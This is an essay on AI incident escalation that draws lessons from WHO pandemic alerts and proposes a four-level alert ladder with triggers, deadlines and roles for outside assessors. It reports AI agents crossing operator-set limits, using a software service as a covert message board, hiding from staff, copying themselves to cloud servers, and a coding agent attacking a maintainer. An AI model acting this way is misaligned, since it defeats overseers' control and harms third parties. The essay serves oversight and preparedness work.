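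*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier clusters of similar illness that a public surveillance programme picked up in the region in March and April, beginning with a suspected Ebola case whose laboratory results were never resolved. Some of the clusters may have had other causes. Uganda detected its own outbreak within six days and had recorded only 20 cases by 8 July, though it was dealing mostly with infected travellers and had no war in the affected area.

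| Alarm | Time since the outbreak became known | Known cases when WHO raised it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, phase 6, June 2009 | About eight weeks | Nearly 30,000 | The level ignored severity but activated expensive contracts |
| Ebola, August 2014 | Four and a half months | About 1,700 | Officials feared the side effects of declaring |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | One month | About 7,800 | Many governments waited |
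| Ebola, May 2026 | Two days after confirmation | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | The virus had spread undetected for weeks or months |

A company that sets deadlines for escalating an alert but leaves some of its models unmonitored may repeat the mistake of 2026. The way the Congolese tests failed should also worry anyone who runs AI evaluations. The tests worked on the species their makers expected but not on the one that had arrived, so negative results were falsely reassuring.

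### Did countries act once they heard the alarm?

On 30 January 2020, when there were 82 confirmed cases outside China, WHO declared an emergency over the new coronavirus. This was the highest alarm then available under international law, according to WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March, when there were more than 37,000 cases outside China.

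The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that February 2020 had been "a lost month". Many governments waited to see what would happen, but a few acted sooner. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February and was soon testing thousands of people a day. The United States restricted entry from China, against WHO's advice, but its early test kits were faulty and it did little testing until March.

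Many people remember 11 March, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, as the moment the world reacted, even though the word had no legal force. Governments may have been responding more to what they could see in Italy, which had locked down the whole country two days earlier because its hospitals were filling up. WHO may therefore have needed more than a stronger word, which is what the new top level supplies.

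If so, a higher level won't help much unless governments have already decided how they will respond to it. WHO's recommendations are not binding, and the 2020 declaration didn't commit any government to buying tests or preparing hospital beds. A company's if-then commitment is much stronger in this respect because it sets the response in advance. Governments usually have no such plan for an AI alert, so they would have to start working out a response when it arrived.

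Such a plan includes money. The 2011 review recommended a contingency fund that WHO could draw on in an emergency. Five years after H1N1, Fineberg knew of no steps towards one, according to *Fineberg*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota. WHO has since created a fund, and by 20 May 2026 Tedros had approved $3.9 million from it for the Ebola response. The sum is small for such an epidemic, but WHO could spend it without waiting for donors to decide.

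### How an alert ends

People tolerate a disruptive alert more readily if they know how it will end, and they take an alert less seriously if it lasts too long, as they may after repeated false alarms. Under the Regulations, an emergency is over when the event no longer meets the definition. The accompanying recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so someone has to justify keeping them. WHO declared the H1N1 pandemic over on 10 August 2010 and the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023. Despite these rules, the polio emergency that WHO declared in May 2014 was still in force eleven years later.

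An automatic end date suits AI measures that restrict other people, such as limits on who may use a released model, because a company or a government might otherwise leave them in place out of habit. Automatically ending a halt on a test would be dangerous, as OpenAI's brief pause before the Hugging Face attack showed. By default, the test should stay off until somebody shows that the cause of the halt is gone.

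### China's four phases

China already treats AI accidents as something its disaster system should handle. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts with the country's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Unlike WHO's old pandemic phases, which described the behaviour of the virus, these phases describe what officials should be doing.

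The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues think China's system is weakest in the work done before an emergency. China's rules require assessments before release and reports of incidents, but they mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. The researchers would fill the gap with frontier safety frameworks, which fit the first two phases. Writing the framework counts as preparation, and running its tests at set intervals counts as monitoring. They want regulators to make both compulsory, because Chinese companies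 have so far made mostly voluntary promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results.

The proposal has an advantage over Western frameworks because its later phases already exist. Officials know who leads a rescue and who pays for rebuilding. But those arrangements grew out of floods and epidemics, and an official who is good at evacuations may not know how to respond to stolen model weights. The four severity levels also apply to incidents that have already happened, so someone would still have to decide which test results belong on the scale.

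### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Many people can see evidence of an epidemic. Doctors notice strange deaths, laboratories in other countries sequence the virus, and WHO can collect reports that a government would have preferred to keep quiet. A dangerous AI model may exist only inside one company, which runs the tests, interprets them and loses money if the results are bad. Governments have a similar conflict of interest, since reporting an outbreak can reduce their trade and tourism, so the Regulations don't rely on them alone. An alert system for AI would need its own independent sources, such as evaluators inside the companies, protected whistleblowers, and the firms whose computers get attacked.

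WHO can also learn from past outbreaks. It declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and doctors have studied influenza and Ebola for decades, so Tedros could recognise a large outbreak from eight confirmed cases. No one has seen an AI catastrophe develop from its first signs, so the thresholds in any AI scale will be partly guesses, and its designers should expect to revise them. A virus also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but evaluators can no longer safely assume this of AI models.

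The most important difference between AI and a pandemic is that a model can be contained completely while it is still on its developer's servers. The people who first notice the danger are often the ones who can switch it off. H1N1 was in several countries within days of being identified, and the 2011 review found that containing it had never really been feasible. An alarm raised while a model is still on its developer's servers is therefore far more useful than even the earliest WHO alarm. Once the weights are out and copies are running on other people's machines, the model is comparable to a disease.

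## What would a workable set of triggers look like?

An alarm that sounds while a model is still on its developer's servers needs triggers that can be met before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues designed a scheme that includes some triggers of this kind and tested it on ten incidents to see where it would fail. They found no earlier work that had tested AI escalation rules on real cases.

The scheme helps officials decide whether an incident needs an international response. They work through eight criteria in order:

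1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because the system was military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model itself?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was that harm on a five-level scale?
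6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard".

A yes to the third question triggers immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This rule was modelled on WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that a developer that detects the theft of its weights is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. A rule that required confirmed harm would therefore depend on information the developer may never have.

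The fourth question lets officials judge related incidents together. European financial rules already require banks to do this for computer failures with the same cause. Doing so would have helped at OpenAI, where staff dealt separately with several alerts about the same software service, although the alerts were much more alarming together.

The near-miss rule applies when an incident did little harm but could have done much more. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The near-miss rule produced an alert, although the harm was too small to trigger a rule based on actual harm.

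### Ten incidents, three of them discarded

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers using Claude for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | The Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work |
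| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military AI that selects targets; OpenAI's silence about the Tumbler Ridge attacker |

The ricin case dropped out at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That is a questionable result for an early-warning scheme. A developer may have chat records that could show whether AI was involved, so it would be safer to keep the case open until the developer had checked.

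Gomez and colleagues ruled out the Tumbler Ridge case because they counted ChatGPT as a possible way of detecting the danger, not as a cause. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, so even the answer to the first question can depend on a disputed fact. The military exclusion is more worrying because it comes before the immediate triggers. If a country's law excludes military systems, officials would dismiss a case in which people lost control of one before they reached the question about control.

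The deepfakes show both the value of grouping and its limits. At the peak, people were making about 6,700 images an hour, but no single image would have justified an international response. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case for its combined severity. But they report that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, it didn't reach the second-highest level of harm in any category, including psychological harm. Their conclusions therefore rested partly on their own judgement that the harm was severe.

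Their most important finding is that a trigger fails if nobody holds the data it needs. Developers can see a model misbehave, but often only other people see the consequences, and those people don't know what the model did. The Russian influence campaign left no sign in any developer's systems, so better-worded rules would not have helped developers catch it. Intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover it.

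Ten incidents is a small sample, and the scheme's designers also judged how well it worked. All ten were events in the outside world, so the exercise provides little guidance on what to do with an alarming test result.

### Report early, pause later

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) deals more directly with test results. It proposes rules for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Staff would have to report a dangerous ability at a threshold set a "significant buffer" below the level that required a pause.

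The buffer between the reporting threshold and the pause threshold has to be wide enough to give people time to prepare the safeguards. As a hypothetical example, if scores on a test rose by five points a month and the safeguards took six months to build, the buffer should be at least 30 points. Even that may be too little, because progress can come in jumps. The score on Sandbox Bench rose by 41 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

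Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also wants reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the project increases its effective computing power by a set amount. Effective computing power takes into account better algorithms as well as more chips.

Urgent reports would travel by a separate channel, modelled on one that American agencies set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. Such messages had taken about nine and a half hours on average to arrive, and within a year the new channel was delivering them in under an hour. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious halt. To restart the run, the team would have to persuade the project's board, with evidence, that continuing was safe.

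Giving staff the authority to stop a run isn't enough, since OpenAI's on-call staff had it on 27 June 2026 and chose to let the run continue. The company's later 30-minute rule is better because it makes stopping the default.

Governments also need to know how they would respond to a warning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they plan around the abilities they would need in a crisis, rather than around the crisis they think most likely. Britain ranked pandemic influenza first on its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

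For AI, officials might imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 such abilities and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per ability, so the numbers are only illustrative. The method also doesn't cover when to act, so officials would still need triggers, and those work only if the government can respond.

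### A ladder in four levels

The ladder below combines these proposals with the cases described earlier. Nobody has adopted or tested it, and the boundaries between its levels are matters of judgement.

| Observed result | Corroboration needed | Response | Whom to tell | Deadline | What ends the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Early warning.** A model passes a reporting threshold, or an agent makes one failed attempt to cross a limit | None | Run a harder and different test; look for related cases; start preparing safeguards | The company's safety staff and outside assessors | One week | The harder test rules out the ability, or a review explains the attempt |
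| **2. Danger not excluded.** Good tests can't rule out a dangerous ability | None for safeguards or a short pause; a different kind of test before anything drastic | Pause work that lacks the necessary safeguards; give nobody new access | A named government agency, in confidence, with a probability | 72 hours | Tests rule out the ability, or an outside assessor agrees that the safeguards are adequate |
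| **3. Control failure.** An agent crosses a limit its operator set, or repeatedly tries to | None; staff must show that the alert is false | Stop that run and similar ones | Outside assessors, the agency and any victims | 30 minutes to stop; victims at once; the agency within 72 hours | The company shows that the cause is gone, and an outside assessor agrees |
| **4. Emergency.** Weights leave the developer's control, a model runs where its developer can't stop it, agents hide from staff, or a model gives somebody serious help with a mass-casualty weapon | One credible sign to cut connections and call the agency; a second, independent sign before a public alarm | Cut off the affected systems or user; the government leads the response | The agency's emergency desk, then anyone who can reduce the harm | One hour | The government ends it, after reviews at least every three months |

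The gap between levels 1 and 2 is Hastings-Woodhouse's buffer. Level 4 relies mostly on Gomez and colleagues' immediate triggers. The 72-hour deadline comes from the New York and Illinois laws, and the three-month review comes from WHO's rules. The one-week and one-hour deadlines are judgements.

No level depends on an agent's motive. Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, because people can rarely establish it in time. A notice at any level should report separately how much harm the model could do and how far it has already spread.

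At level 2, the last column would have required OpenAI to get an outside assessor's agreement that Astra's safeguards were adequate. The UK's AI Security Institute had not finished its monitoring tests and could reasonably have asked for more time.

### Three results on the ladder

The model in the earlier example, which scores 60% on a virology test while it sits on an isolated server, is at least at level 1 because its score passes a reporting threshold. If further tests can't rule out that it would help a novice make a weapon, it moves to level 2.

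People could reasonably disagree about that move. A sceptic can point to the laboratory trial with novices, and someone more worried can reply that it was small and used older models. They could still agree to add safeguards before anyone connects the server. They would disagree about whether to pause work and notify the agency, but this disagreement would matter less if the pause were short.

**Agents using a software service as a message board.** This is the alert of 27 June. The agents had crossed a limit, so the run would go straight to level 3 and stop within 30 minutes unless staff could show that the alert was false. The alert was true, so the run would have been stopped.

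Deciding when to restart is harder. OpenAI had closed the security holes it knew of before it resumed testing on 7 July. An assessor who blamed the holes might have agreed to resume, but one who blamed impossible exercises and very persistent agents would have refused. People would also disagree about which runs count as similar. Stopping every hacking test is a fairly small sacrifice, but stopping all reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did for some models, is a much larger one.

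**An unexplained upload.** Suppose a monitor detects a file about the size of a model's weights being sent to an unknown address, and 19 in 20 such alerts turn out to be backups that somebody forgot to register. A 5% chance of theft easily justifies cutting the connection, since a false alarm would delay a backup by an hour. It also justifies calling the agency, provided the company tells the agency that the chance is 5%.

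That evidence is not enough for a public alarm, so staff would check the access records for the weights. If those records are missing, some people would wait, because a false report that a powerful model has been stolen could make another government do something rash. Others would warn cloud companies immediately, because a thief needs only a few hours to make more copies. A confidential warning to the cloud companies seems better, but it could leak.

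### Who should decide?

Company executives know the most and can act fastest, but their companies lose money if work is delayed. Outside reviewers have less at stake but can be slow. METR's review of whether Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold covered the company's models as of 15 July 2026 but came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. This did no obvious harm, but a wait that long would make an outside opinion useless in an emergency.

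Assessors should be able to work faster inside the company they are assessing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October the company began giving six METR staff "employee-like access", including company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the company as saying that it can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model design, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified.

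In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November:

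- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
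- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

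Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction excludes some of the most important cases. An unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be able to act on them, but the public won't see them.

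Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Those messages matter because the important fact on 27 June was what the on-call staff had said to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

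Assessors also need some influence over the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if assessors' findings have little influence. On the ladder, the company needs their agreement to end a level 2 alert by relying on safeguards, or to end any level 3 alert. This gives them real power without letting them run the company. It also gives the company a reason to choose lenient assessors, so the government should approve the list of assessors. One group can work across several companies, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

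Unlike an assessor, a government can order a company to stop, and it can combine reports from rival companies with its own intelligence. Amodei's plan would give it power to block risky training. But a government may lack the expertise to judge a test result, and may be reluctant to raise an alarm if it sees AI as a race. It should therefore settle disputes between companies and assessors, and take charge at level 4, where the response involves other people's computers. Whichever employee sees the problem should call the first halt.

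### Can a company game the triggers or argue them away?

Fixed triggers give a company an incentive to satisfy the test without reducing the danger, for example by training a model on questions like those in the test or splitting a large incident into several small ones. A trigger based on a single number is especially easy to avoid. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both of California's numerical thresholds. The European financial rules are harder to evade because they count clients affected, hours of disruption, countries involved and money lost.

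Fixed triggers also go out of date. American emergency planners based a list of necessary abilities on 15 scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, those scenarios still shaped the list long after the threats had changed.

The ladder partly avoids this because it fixes the responses and lets the tests change. A virology benchmark may be useless within a year, but "weights leave the developer's control" will still mean the same thing in five years. The company would name the deciding tests before each model was ready, and an outside assessor would keep some of the questions secret.

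But flexibility also lets a company change a threshold when a model gets close to it. The company can say that the old test was crude, that its safeguards have improved or that competitors are no safer, and sometimes it will be right. A change to a threshold should therefore apply only to the next model, unless it makes the rule stricter. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but it would have to judge the current model by the old one.

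*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online post, proposes a much stronger remedy. It would have companies act as if they had written their commitments in 2020, when people might have promised to pause if an AI seemed deceptive, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done or nearly done all of these things. The post therefore calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are warranted and companies have put them in place.

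Comparing results with thresholds set years ago helps show how far standards have moved. People get used to each new ability when the last one did no harm, and something that would have alarmed them a few years ago starts to look normal. But old thresholds can also be wrong. An escape in a toy example was a reasonable worry in 2020, yet it has turned out to be a poor sign of catastrophe by itself. Applied strictly, the thresholds would have stopped development over fairly weak agents. The pause would also be hard to end, since safety researchers may never agree on when to lift it.

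Companies started writing their promises down in 2023, so we also don't need to guess what they would have promised. A company that drops or loosens a promise should have to show what it has learned about the danger since making it. Anthropic could do this for its replication threshold, but it would have had more trouble doing so for its promise to pause, which it dropped because of competitors.

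### Would an alarm speed up rivals?

A company that announces a dangerous ability also tells its rivals that the ability is possible, and perhaps how to get it. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". A public alarm could also persuade a government that it is falling behind and should spend more.

Both effects are plausible and are a good reason to start with confidential reports. Levels 1 to 3 don't require a public announcement, and an agency can respond to "about 5%" without knowing how a model works. If the public needs to know, the company can describe the danger and leave out the training method. OpenAI's notice about Astra described a jump in hacking ability, which rivals would have discovered anyway when OpenAI released the model.

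Secrecy can also do harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for software flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. But it would be dangerous if an agent were already inside somebody else's network, because the victim would also have to wait to find out. An assessor who learns of a level 3 or 4 event should therefore be free to call the agency and any victim at once, even if the published report has to wait.
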